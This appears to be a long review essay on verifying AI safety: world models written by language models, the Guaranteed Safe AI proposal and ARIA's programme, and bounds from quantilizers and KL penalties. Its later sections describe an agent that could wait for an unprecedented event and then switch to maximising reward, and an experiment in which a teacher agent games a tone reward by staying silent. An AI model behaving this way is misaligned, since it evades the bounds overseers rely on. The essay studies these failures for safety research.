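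Five language models wrote 410 formal models in total. A mechanical check first tested whether the code runs, probabilities add up to one and actions lead to defined states. A second check compared each formal model's structure with a reference. Coverage is the share of the reference that the formal model reproduces, and precision is the share of the formal model that the reference supports. Their harmonic mean, F1, is 1 for a perfect match. For the games, the comparison covered the first three moves and ignored differences in names. A third check used a list of things each formal model should include or avoid.

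| | Games | Open-ended situations | Local norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models generated | 135 | 135 | 140 |
| Passed the mechanical check | 134 | 104 | 125 |
| Average F1 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

The F1 score for games can't be compared with the other two, which were scored more loosely, against lists of expected features. Only 28 of the 134 valid game models matched the reference exactly. Even with identical prompts and the randomness setting at zero, all three of a language model's attempts at a game matched the reference in only four of 45 cases.

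In the games, the language models mostly added structure that the reference did not support. One game's rules explicitly limited bids to two levels, but Claude Opus 5 wrote a version with four levels and 101 states. All 27 of its game models passed the mechanical check, but on average only 14% of their structure had support in the reference.

In the open-ended situations, four of the five language models reproduced only 21% to 38% of the expected features. Averaged over the scenarios, the generated models had about half as many players as the reference required. Ten of 11 valid models from Claude Opus 5 included chance events, compared with one of 11 from GPT-5.6 Sol. All 11 from Claude gave at least one player a choice between actions, but only one from GPT-5.6 Sol did.

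Djaffal and colleagues compared versions of the local-norm scenarios with and without the country's name. Naming the country lowered the structural match for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen 3.8 by up to 0.144, but changed the checklist scores by at most 0.019. In a further test, a workplace robot receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, with no evidence. With the label "Crowded India", Llama 3.3 wrote an eight-state model in which punishment could come two steps after the analysis of evidence. With "USA (Native American)", it wrote a 16-state chain. Each condition had only one attempt, so chance may explain part of the difference. Independent reviewers have not yet judged whether any of these changes are justified.

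The low F1 scores probably exaggerate how bad the models are. A model that splits one state into two can score lower even if it is just as correct as the reference. Three of the ten toy models, which the researchers wrote by hand to be correct, scored only 0.68 to 0.78. Under a simpler scoring method, the game models average about 0.72 instead of 0.37. Still, bids that the rules forbid are plainly wrong, and neither the mechanical check nor the checklist caught them.

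### Safety quantities computed from the wrong model

Several proposals for safe AI use a world model to compute things such as which outcomes are reachable, whether an action is reversible, or how much power people keep to influence events. Djaffal and colleagues argue that errors in the model carry over into all of these results. They did not measure this effect, but their examples show how it could arise.

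In the example of the complaint about the manager, one generated model included an ending in which the company acts on the unverified claim. Others had only one ending, in which the complaint is passed to an inquiry. If a verifier uses a model without the first ending to calculate the probability of acting on an unverified claim, it will get zero for every policy. That result is correct for the model but does not measure the company's risk. Similarly, a single invented transition back to an earlier state can make a permanent action look reversible.

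Empowerment measures how much a person's choices affect what happens. For one move in a world without chance, it equals log₂ n, where n is the number of different outcomes the person can bring about. In the bidding game, a player with two bids that lead to different outcomes has an empowerment of 1 bit. With four such bids, it rises to 2 bits, though the real situation has not changed.

Omissions are more dangerous. If a world model omits people's choices, each person's empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0, which no action by an agent can reduce, so a rule that forbids the agent to reduce people's empowerment would permit every action. Ten of the 11 open-ended models from GPT-5.6 Sol give no player a choice.

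### Checking a policy in a hand-written world

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, used environments that people had written by hand instead of generated world models, with the language model as the policy. Their tool describes the starting state in a prompt, extracts an action from the answer, and adds every state that action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until there are no more, so it never examines states that the policy cannot reach. Each prompt contains only the current state, which makes the policy memoryless, and a fixed random seed gives the same prompt the same answer every time.

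The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. A program called Storm then evaluates a formula in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). For example, P(F bankruptcy) is the probability that a trader eventually goes bankrupt, where F means "at some future time". Storm solves the equations

x(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) x(s′),

where x(s) is the probability of eventual harm from state s. It equals 1 in harmful states and 0 in states from which harm is impossible.

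Suppose that each day a trader has a 1% chance of going bankrupt and a 4% chance of reaching its target and stopping, and otherwise nothing changes. The probability x that it ever goes bankrupt satisfies x = 0.01 + 0.95x, so x is exactly 20%. But if the real daily risk of bankruptcy is 2%, the answer becomes 0.02/0.06, or about 33%. The calculation is exact in both cases, but only evidence about real markets can show which daily risk is right.

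Gross and colleagues tested five small open models in three simple environments. The policies reached between 4 and 691 states. The largest case took about 11 minutes, and one model that writes out its reasoning ran past the five-hour limit. In a taxi game, three of the five models were certain to run out of fuel. On a four-by-four grid of slippery ice, four of the five fell into a hole with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a conventionally trained policy.

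The fifth, a Mistral model, never fell in, but its policy could reach only four squares, and the shortest route to the goal passes through seven. The numbers of states and transitions fit a policy that keeps pushing against the top edge and sliding along it in both directions. Its probability of harm was zero because it never left those four squares, and the specification did not require it to reach the goal.

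The guarantee applies only to the hand-written world. In the stock market environment, the state is five numbers, and a programmer chose how prices move. A new prompt or seed would also require a new check, since either could change any action. Agents with memory are harder to check, because each history counts as a separate state. If every step can bring ten different replies, there are 10²⁰ possible histories after 20 steps.

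### What validation would require

Someone has to compare a world model with the real world, whether people or language models wrote it. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of evidence for learned driving simulators, adapted from existing safety standards. A simulator has to pass each level before it is tested at the next. The last column of the table shows how each test would apply to an agent that deals with people.

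| Level | Evidence for a driving simulator | Where people react to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the video looks realistic | easy to pass, since fluent dialogue is cheap |
| 1 | different commands lead to correspondingly different futures | testable by changing a message and comparing the predicted replies |
| 2 | predictions hold within stated conditions and for a stated time, and the system rejects inputs outside them | the agent's own behaviour may push people outside the conditions |
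| 3 | engineers can tell simulator errors from policy errors | difficult, since a customer who leaves rarely gives a reason |
| 4 | success in the simulator predicts success in reality | measurable in a trial, but may not last after wider release |

Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to two simulators, Vista and Epona, but did not test rejection of unfamiliar inputs or either of the two highest levels. Vista's videos were more realistic by the standard measures, but Epona carried out the commanded manoeuvre in 54% of clips and Vista in 33%. Guessing would give 12.5%. Epona's average path error stayed within half a lane for 3.2 seconds, and Vista's for 1.6. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² from 30 m/s needs 7.5 seconds to stop, so neither could simulate the whole manoeuvre with that accuracy. These figures compare the simulated path with the command rather than with a real car's path.

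Logs of past events are an obvious source of evidence, but they contain only the actions that somebody took. Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raised the same problem about driving simulators, since a simulator's accuracy with one policy is no evidence of its accuracy with another.

Engineers can often fill this gap for software by running the missing actions in a copy of the system, as Long and colleagues did with the text games, but outsiders have no copy of most websites. Nobody can replay an event with people, because a customer who has read one message cannot respond to another as if the first had never arrived. A company can assign messages at random to comparable customers and measure the average effect. The result is good evidence about those customers at that time, but by the 3/n rule it provides little information about rare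 harms.

Monitoring for surprise during use can detect some of the remaining errors. If the model gave an observation probability p, the observation's surprise is −ln p, which is about 0.01 when p is 99% and 6.9 when p is 0.1%. Conformal prediction, one of the methods that Oefinger and colleagues suggest, sets the alarm threshold from past errors. An alarm that sounds when an error exceeds 99% of past errors will sound falsely in about 1% of new cases, provided that they come from the same mix as the old ones.

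This monitoring carries over fairly well to software. When a website changes its layout or returns an unfamiliar error, the mismatch shows up immediately and the agent can stop. But like the onboard check on an intruding aircraft, the monitor reacts only after the event, which is too late if the agent has already sent a payment.

People can also change the mix of cases in response to what the agent does. Suppose a customer-service agent grants refunds to anyone who describes a damaged parcel in a certain way. Fraudsters who discover this will copy the wording of honest customers. Each new message looks ordinary and the model predicts it well, so the alarm does not go off even as the share of fraudulent claims rises.

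## The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal and the ARIA programme

Nobody has yet validated a model of how people respond to an agent's messages. Anyone who wants to prove that AI systems are safe in general therefore has to explain how a guarantee can hold even if the world model is incomplete or partly wrong. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) attempts such an explanation. Its 17 authors include the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. The first author, David Dalrymple, launched a £59 million research programme on similar ideas at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body.

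The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal takes its standard of evidence from older branches of engineering. It cites the example of bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s. A better theory of structures later reduced failures to below 0.4% per decade. The proposal calls for developers of powerful AI systems to provide similar quantitative evidence before deployment.

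### Graded options

A Guaranteed Safe AI system has a world model, a specification and a verifier. The specification should express how much risk a society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. The verifier's guarantee can be a proof that harm never occurs in the model, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that converges to such a bound as computing time increases.

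Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each component by how much safety each option would provide if it worked. The table shows three levels from each component's scale.

| | Low | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
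| Specification (0–7) | 2: plain language that a black-box AI interprets | 4: formal logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | 2: a standard set of tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* counts only the top three levels of verifier as strong enough. A level 8 verifier reports how much of the state space remains unchecked when the search stops, and a level 9 verifier gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure. A formal proof at level 9 is sufficient even if no human can follow it, because a program of a few hundred lines can check it.

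The simulators that Alibaba's Qwen team and others trained to predict the next screen would be at level 1 for world models. Formal models that a language model writes from a description could reach level 2 or 3, depending on how thoroughly experts audit them. Bengio's approach, which weighs many hypotheses by the evidence for them, would usually be at level 2. A single system can also mix levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest level 5 for a system's sensors but say that this rigour is not available for social phenomena.

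Specifications become harder to write as the setting becomes more open. For a self-driving car, engineers can define a collision without defining what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world, so a specification that forbids harmful advice needs a detailed world model. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful avoids this, but requires a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs.

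### Models that allow too much

The most important technical idea in the proposal is that a world model can be inaccurate and still support a guarantee, provided that it errs in one direction. Let R(x, u) be the set of states that could really follow when the system takes action u in state x, and let M(x, u) be the set that the model allows. The model over-approximates reality if

R(x, u) ⊆ M(x, u)

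for every x and u that can arise. By induction, every real course of events is then also a possible course of events in the model. If the verifier shows that none of the model's courses leads to harm, no real one does either. M can include any number of events that never happen, so a model that is useless for forecasting can be perfectly good for a proof.

The seL4 proof lets user programs do anything to the memory they can access, whereas the theorem about safe advisories for aircraft allows the intruder aircraft only one straight path.

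Dalrymple and colleagues propose to treat people as seL4 treats user programs. They doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, because such a model would amount to a general AI. Instead, the world model can list each person's possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier must check the specification against every combination of those behaviours.

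The drawback of a larger set is that it rules out more actions. Suppose a delivery robot needs one second to stop. No human runs faster than 13 metres per second, so nobody can reach the robot while it is still moving if everyone is more than 13 metres from its stopping path when it starts to brake. That speed limit is about as reliable as a fact about people can be, but it would keep the robot out of any busy street. If the designers assume a walking pace of 2 metres per second, the distance falls to 2 metres, but the proof no longer covers anyone who runs.

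Safety is harder to prove for messages. Suppose a company wants to prove that its agent's emails will never make a customer leave. Muscles limit how fast a customer can run, but nothing comparable limits what a customer may decide after reading an email. Any set of reactions guaranteed to be complete must include leaving, whatever the email says, so the verifier would reject every policy that sends emails. To get a useful result, someone has to exclude some reactions, for example by assuming that nobody leaves because of a polite reminder, and each such assumption about people needs validation.

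Over-approximation works with people when something other than their choices limits the harm. For example, if a bank enforces a spending cap, the cap holds even in a model where every seller can tell any lie.

Dalrymple and colleagues also consider a model that is occasionally wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that is certain to be safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

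(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Small errors add up over many steps, as in a long simulation. Someone also has to establish ε, and in a social setting ε may depend on the policy. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" gives an example of this when it criticises testing. Human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, so a million safe miles may be weak evidence about later risk. A world model fitted to traffic from those miles would have the same problem.

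### Moving the problem to the model

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that a proof relative to a world model hasn't solved the safety problem and has only "moved it around a bit", because the developer now has to convince others that the model matches the real world. He would rather see that effort go directly into threat modelling, which means listing the possible harms and explaining why each would or would not occur. Hatfield-Dodds says he likes formal verification, and he maintains Hypothesis, a tool that searches for inputs that make a program violate its stated properties. Dalrymple and colleagues thank him for his feedback on their paper.

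He also argues that the weights of even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, are far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers would make the task easier, but he thinks the conclusions would then be irrelevant. This objection is weaker against the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, which also lets the verifier check a model's output, such as a plan or code, without analysing the network that produced it.

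Moving the problem to the world model helps if that model is simpler than the policy. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than any policy that plays chess well, so anyone can check the rules on which a proof about a chess program rests. The laws of motion have the same advantage, but models of people seem to lack it. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say that an accurate model of human behaviour would be as complex as a general AI. Hatfield-Dodds seems to be right in this case, since checking the model could be as hard as checking the policy.

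*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) is the longest published criticism. Andrew Dickson argues that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology do not have complete sets of symbolic rules. His main example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to prove that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

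Prediction would require initial conditions even if the rules were complete. Dickson argues that to predict exactly how a new virus affects a person, a computer would have to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Measuring the initial conditions is equally far off. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A whole brain at the same level of detail would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

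He extends his argument to social systems with the example of a chatbot that must not spread misinformation. The developer cannot know whether a reader will post an answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, and so cannot tell whose minds the world model should include. The specification is also unclear, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context. This example is a more serious problem for the proposal than the virus, because a faster computer and better measurements might eventually help with the virus but would not settle which misleading truths count as harm.

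A reader of Dickson's essay objected that it attacks a more ambitious proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues make. Their near-term examples include a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The objection is partly fair, because such a machine could compare each order with a list, without simulating a body. But their paper also describes an AI system that would check, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. That check would require knowledge of biology that Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both say is missing.

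### Which replies apply to people

Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the paper, replied to Dickson that the fundamental laws of physics are known. He argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything in ordinary human experience, and engineers have formal models of fluids, materials and circuits that are consistent with those laws. This answers the claim that physics has no complete rules, at least for everyday energies, but it does not supply the initial conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Likewise, a bank's depositors are made of atoms that obey known equations, but nobody can use those equations to calculate when they will withdraw their money.

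Omohundro's other reply is stronger. He argues that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones whose safety is provable. For example, a DNA synthesiser could refuse any order that lacks a valid digital signature from a regulator or a government database of safe sequences. The proof would then cover only the signature check, and biologists would decide which sequences to sign. This shifts the biological problem again, but this time to people who can examine each case and refuse when they are unsure.

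People can also design institutions for verification. For example, a bank can require two signatures on a large payment. But two officials can sign a fraudulent payment, and a proof that the bank required both signatures would still be correct.

Designing for verification also works only for systems that the designers control, which excludes most servers an agent contacts on the open internet. Omohundro hopes verified systems will eventually replace insecure infrastructure, but he expects the transition to be difficult.

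In their online discussion of the paper, the authors also point to cryptography and aircraft controllers as fields where engineers obtain guarantees from incomplete models. A proof about an encryption scheme assumes that the attacker has limited computing power and that some mathematical problem, such as factoring very large numbers, is too hard to solve with that power. It assumes almost nothing about what the attacker wants or tries. Similarly, a proof about an aircraft controller assumes a maximum gust strength without predicting individual gusts.

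The example from cryptography applies to people better than Omohundro's appeal to physics does, because it holds against strangers whatever their intentions. But it only covers harms that the mathematical problem prevents, such as reading a message without the key. The proof does not apply if a caller persuades an employee to reveal the key. Most of the harm that a language-model agent might do by influencing people is more like this kind of persuasion than like code-breaking.

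Dalrymple and colleagues also give a more general reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. In the most worrying scenarios, an AI system carries out complicated plans with high reliability, and they infer that if such a system is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. That is plausible for those scenarios, but less so for everyday social harm. A fraudster who sends a million emails can profit if one recipient in 10,000 pays, without needing to know which ones will, but a proof that no one will pay has to cover every recipient. An attacker can also adjust the plan after seeing how people react, whereas a proof has to account for every reaction in advance.

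Finally, they argue that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is useful because a regulator can dispute the claim that no car brakes harder than 8 m/s² only if it is stated rather than buried in training data. But a stated assumption can still be false. If no model of people is accurate enough to prove some specification, then by their own argument probably nobody can ensure that it holds, even with their method.

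Dalrymple and colleagues propose adding a monitor that checks for signs that the model is wrong, and a backup system that takes over when it finds them. They also suggest approving a system for a limited time and shutting it down unless it passes verification again. A short approval period makes the proof easier and limits the effect of gradual changes in behaviour. It helps less with sudden changes such as bank runs, which can begin and end within a few days.

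### ARIA's original plan

The British programme was meant to test these ideas on working systems. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check another AI system's actions against a world model and a specification. One part of the work would build tools for writing models and checking proofs, the second would train AI systems that a verifier could check, and the third would apply the results.

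The planned uses were mostly "cyber-physical", meaning that software controls or guides a physical operation. Dalrymple's examples included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and organising clinical trials. He wanted at least one demonstration in a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. He also wanted models from different fields to work together, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model would change electricity demand in a grid model. The programme's scope therefore included some human behaviour from the start.

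The demonstration also had a political purpose. Dalrymple hoped to convince scientists that AI with quantitative guarantees could defend humanity against rogue AI systems within 15 years and meanwhile provide more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. In his simplified game-theoretic model, rival developers would then have reason to agree to use superhuman AI only under such safeguards.

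### What changed

ARIA planned to award £18 million to a single organisation for the machine-learning part. It cancelled the award in late 2025, shortly before applications closed, and put the money into the tools instead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he had expected. He now thought many of the abilities the money was meant to develop would soon appear anyway, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant.

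ARIA then made cybersecurity the programme's main focus, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. It dropped the planned second phase of cyber-physical projects and let the first-phase projects run to their scheduled end. The original aim was to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than offering a general-purpose chat service. That aim assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA says this assumption has proved false.

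In May 2026, Nora Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new statement of the programme's aims under the old title, *Safeguarded AI*. She writes that the aims changed because of the speed of AI progress and because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

| | 2024 plan | May 2026 plan |
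|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | £18 million for one organisation | cancelled, with the money moved to tools |
| Tools | mainly for cyber-physical systems | also for software, hardware and scientific models |
| First applications | electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials | cybersecurity |
| Wider effect | international agreement on gatekeepers | infrastructure that is harder to attack |

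None of these reasons is that physical modelling failed. Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later applications. One first-phase team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. But cancelling the second phase also ended the planned test of whether gatekeepers could work in such settings, so the programme's history is not evidence for physical modelling either.

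The case for starting with cybersecurity is that AI is making both attacks and proofs easier. The HACMS programme had already shown that verified software can withstand professional attackers, but each proof took a great deal of labour. Dalrymple's suggested first project was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly use the internet instead of dedicated wires. He also expected quicker feedback from work on software. Later events support the concern about attacks. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October 2026 after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

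On a newer version of its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking each verified system. The proofs have to hold "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". That qualification is appropriate, because a verified firewall could guarantee that only authorised machines send commands to a pumping station, but it would not detect that someone had tricked the operator of an authorised machine.

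Some of Dickson's objections reappear in the new plan as research problems. He pointed out that someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether a proof describes the system at the other end. Ammann likewise says that outsiders need good reason to believe a proof concerns the system in front of them, and lists this among the programme's open challenges. She also expects that people will have to concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions as machines take over the search for proofs.

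### Consistency instead of correctness

The new plan also includes scientific models of epidemics, ecosystems, the climate and the economy. Ammann wants to make these complex models easier to audit and use in decisions, rather than to certify a system that acts by itself. The evidence in these fields is mixed and the causes are uncertain, so she suggests the work may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency".

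In logic, a set of claims is consistent if all of them could be true together. A safety proof needs its claims about the environment to be true of the real one. Macroeconomics shows the difference well because it has an exact conservation law. In any period, a country's accounts satisfy

(S − I) + (T − G) + (M − X) = 0,

where S is private saving, I is private investment, T is tax revenue net of benefits, G is government spending, M is imports and X is exports. One sector can spend more than its income only if another spends less. If the government runs a deficit of £50 billion and imports exceed exports by £20 billion, private saving must exceed private investment by £30 billion.

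The equation holds whatever the government does, and a verifier could check that an economic model never violates it, which would catch a model that counts the same money twice. Similar checks could find two teams that had assumed different populations for the same country. These checks are useful for a large model with many contributors. But the equation doesn't limit unemployment, because the accounts balance in a slump as well as in a boom.

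Suppose a government wants to cut spending by £10 billion and considers a fall in national output of more than £8 billion unsafe. One model predicts that the cut will reduce output by £5 billion, and another predicts £15 billion. Both models can satisfy the accounting equation and be internally consistent. A verifier that checks only consistency would accept both, although the cut is safe in one and unsafe in the other.

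If the model is merely consistent, a proof that output will not fall by more than £8 billion therefore shows only what the model's assumptions imply. It would be a reason to expect losses to stay within that limit only if the model were correct. Requiring the model to fit past data as well would exclude some bad models, but Lucas's critique would still apply, because people may respond differently once the policy changes.

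## Safety bounds from trusted policies and sets of hypotheses

Nobody has a world model of markets or of people's reactions that is both complete enough for a proof and tight enough to permit useful work. Some researchers therefore look for guarantees that don't depend on one correct model. One approach limits how far a learned policy can depart from a policy that people already trust, such as an experienced employee's. Another keeps many candidate models and prepares for the worst plausible one.

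### At most C times as likely

Let π(a | h) be the probability that an agent takes action a after history h, and let τ(a | h) be the same probability for a trusted person doing the same job. The world then responds with some observation, whose probability depends on the history and the action. The probability of a whole course of events is the product of all the action probabilities and all the response probabilities. The response probabilities are the same for the agent and the person, so they cancel when we divide one product by the other:

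P_π(events) / P_τ(events) = [π(a₁ | h₁) / τ(a₁ | h₁)] × … × [π(a_T | h_T) / τ(a_T | h_T)].

If this ratio never exceeds C, then adding up all the courses of events that contain a disaster E gives

P_π(E) ≤ C · P_τ(E).

If C is 1,000 and the trusted person would cause a disaster with probability one in a billion, the agent would cause it with probability at most one in a million. This bound holds in any environment, including a market or an office full of people, even if nobody knows how that environment works.

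The cancellation holds only if the world responds to the agent's actions as it would to the same actions from the trusted person. Customers may react differently to the same email if they know a machine wrote it, and the bound would not cover that difference.

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the quantilizer, an agent that satisfies such a bound. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. An ordinary maximiser would search for the most profitable plan. A q-quantilizer starts from the plans a trusted trader might propose, weighted by how likely the trader is to propose each one. It ranks them by expected profit and picks at random from the top fraction q.

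Each plan in that top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the others become impossible, so C is 1/q. Suppose q is 0.001 and one in a million of the trader's plans would crash the market. Even if all of those plans are among the most profitable, the quantilizer picks one of them with probability at most one in a thousand. This bound holds no matter how badly the designers specified the reward.

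*Quantilizers and Generative Models* discusses a simple approximation that draws N plans from a model of human behaviour and uses the best. A plan can be used only if it is drawn, and the chance of drawing it is at most N times its original probability, so C is N here. The same limit applies to rare successes. If one human plan in a billion would solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry, an agent with C at 1,000 has at most a one-in-a-million chance of choosing such a plan.

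The limit has to cover the whole sequence of actions, because small differences at each step can multiply. If an agent is up to 1.1 times as likely as the trusted person to take each action, the ratio over 100 steps can reach 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, and a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster can rise to about 14 in a million. Software could enforce the limit C by keeping a running product of the ratios and restricting how far the agent's next choice may depart from the trusted person's. Once the product reached C, the agent would have to choose with the trusted person's own probabilities or make the product smaller.

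### Limits on the average

Developers of language models already use a related but weaker limit. When they train a model to earn reward, they usually add a penalty for departing from a base model that imitates human text. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(x) ln [π(x) / τ(x)],

where the sum runs over the possible outputs x and τ is now the base model. This is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio over the agent's own outputs, measured in units called nats. Because it is an average, an output can have an enormous ratio as long as the agent produces it rarely. The table shows how little divergence is enough to make a one-in-a-billion event much more likely.

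| New probability of the event | Likelihood ratio | Smallest KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 million | 0.013 |
| 1% | 10 million | 0.15 |
| 10% | 100 million | 1.7 |
| 50% | 500 million | 9.7 |
| 100% | 1 billion | 20.7 |

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows what this training would produce if it worked perfectly. Ideal training would multiply each output's probability under the base model by e^r, where r is the output's reward, then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. If r is 20 units higher for one output than for another, their relative odds change by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. If rewards differ by at most R, no output becomes more than e^R times as likely as under the base model. A penalty can therefore provide a true likelihood-ratio bound, but the bound is useful only if R is small, and actual training only approximates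 the ideal result.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) say in the introduction to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL limit keeps very unlikely bad outcomes very unlikely. As the table shows, this holds only if the limit is tiny. Any finite limit does guarantee that an outcome with probability zero under the base model stays at zero.

### An imitation is not the person

Cohen and colleagues mainly argue that an agent can be close to a base model that imitates trusted people without being close to the people themselves. Suppose a human administrator would never delete a certain database, but the base model assigns deletion a 1% probability because its training data do not rule it out. An agent that copies the base model exactly has a KL divergence of zero from it, but an infinite KL divergence from the administrator, because the agent sometimes deletes the database.

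More data helps only to a limited extent. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the people it imitates behave and gives shorter programs more weight. For each hypothesis, there is a slightly longer one that predicts the same behaviour until some event first happens and reward-maximising behaviour afterwards. No amount of data from before that event can favour one hypothesis over the other. If the longer program needs 20 extra bits, the imitator must give it at least about a millionth of the shorter one's weight.

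An agent can exploit this by waiting for an unprecedented event and then switching to maximising reward. The switch incurs a one-off penalty of about 14 nats for those 20 bits, however long the agent runs afterwards. The penalty rises as simple unprecedented events become scarcer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that it rises more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. As a practical comparison, they point to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

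No computer can run the ideal imitator, so the researchers also tested a real one. One copy of Mixtral, an open language model, played a student in a conversation, and a second copy served as the base model for an agent that played the teacher. The agent earned reward when a separate program judged the student's replies to be positive in tone. The researchers limited the agent's total KL divergence from the base model over a conversation to either 10 or 20 nats.

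With 20 nats of divergence from the base model, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then fell silent too, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum score. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. After those, the base model assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. The agent with 10 nats did the same less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the base model above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

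An agent with a divergence budget of 10 nats can always produce a behaviour that the base model produces with a probability of at least e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that one real conversation in 22,000 contains a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the base model overestimated the probability of this behaviour and the agent exploited the error. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same or rose, so a low average divergence per word gives little reassurance.

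The experiment supports part of the theory. In it, an agent steered an imitator into silence, a simple pattern that people would rarely follow. But silence is a mild failure, and neither model was capable enough to test the claim about advanced agents.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the person gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the system asks a human for help. If the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so any bound relative to the imitator also holds relative to the person. Nobody knows how to compute the imitator efficiently. How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a participant in a discussion on the research group Forethought's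 newsletter.

### The record of the trusted policy

The likelihood-ratio bound uses the trusted policy's disaster rate instead of a world model. This rate is easier to validate than a model of society because people can count disasters without explaining them.

Suppose a company's staff have sent 30 million emails without a disaster. If we treat the emails as independent trials, the 3/n rule puts the true disaster rate below about one in 10 million. An agent with C = 1,000 for each email would then cause a disaster at most once in 10,000 emails. That might be acceptable for an agent that sends ten emails a day, but not for one that sends 10,000.

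The record also has to come from the same job under similar conditions. Staff who each send 50 emails a day have no record of what happens when one sender contacts every customer within an hour. If no bank run occurred during the years on record, the count is little evidence of how the same emails would affect frightened depositors. *When to use quantilization* makes the related assumption that people writing a reward may forget some failures but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. If they do leave those out, a quantilizer can make those mistakes up to C times as common.

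### Pessimism with a mentor

A trusted person can also serve as an adviser instead of a standard of comparison. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that is meant to avoid failures its designers have not thought of. It starts with a set of possible world models and a prior weight for each, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step it does the following:

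1. It takes the most probable models, in order, until together they hold more than a fraction β of the total weight, such as 95%.
2. For each policy, it calculates the expected reward in the worst of these models, and it finds the policy for which this figure is highest.
3. It estimates what a human mentor would earn, using a world model and a model of the mentor drawn at random according to their weights.
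4. If the mentor's figure is higher by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case figure is zero, it lets the mentor act. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

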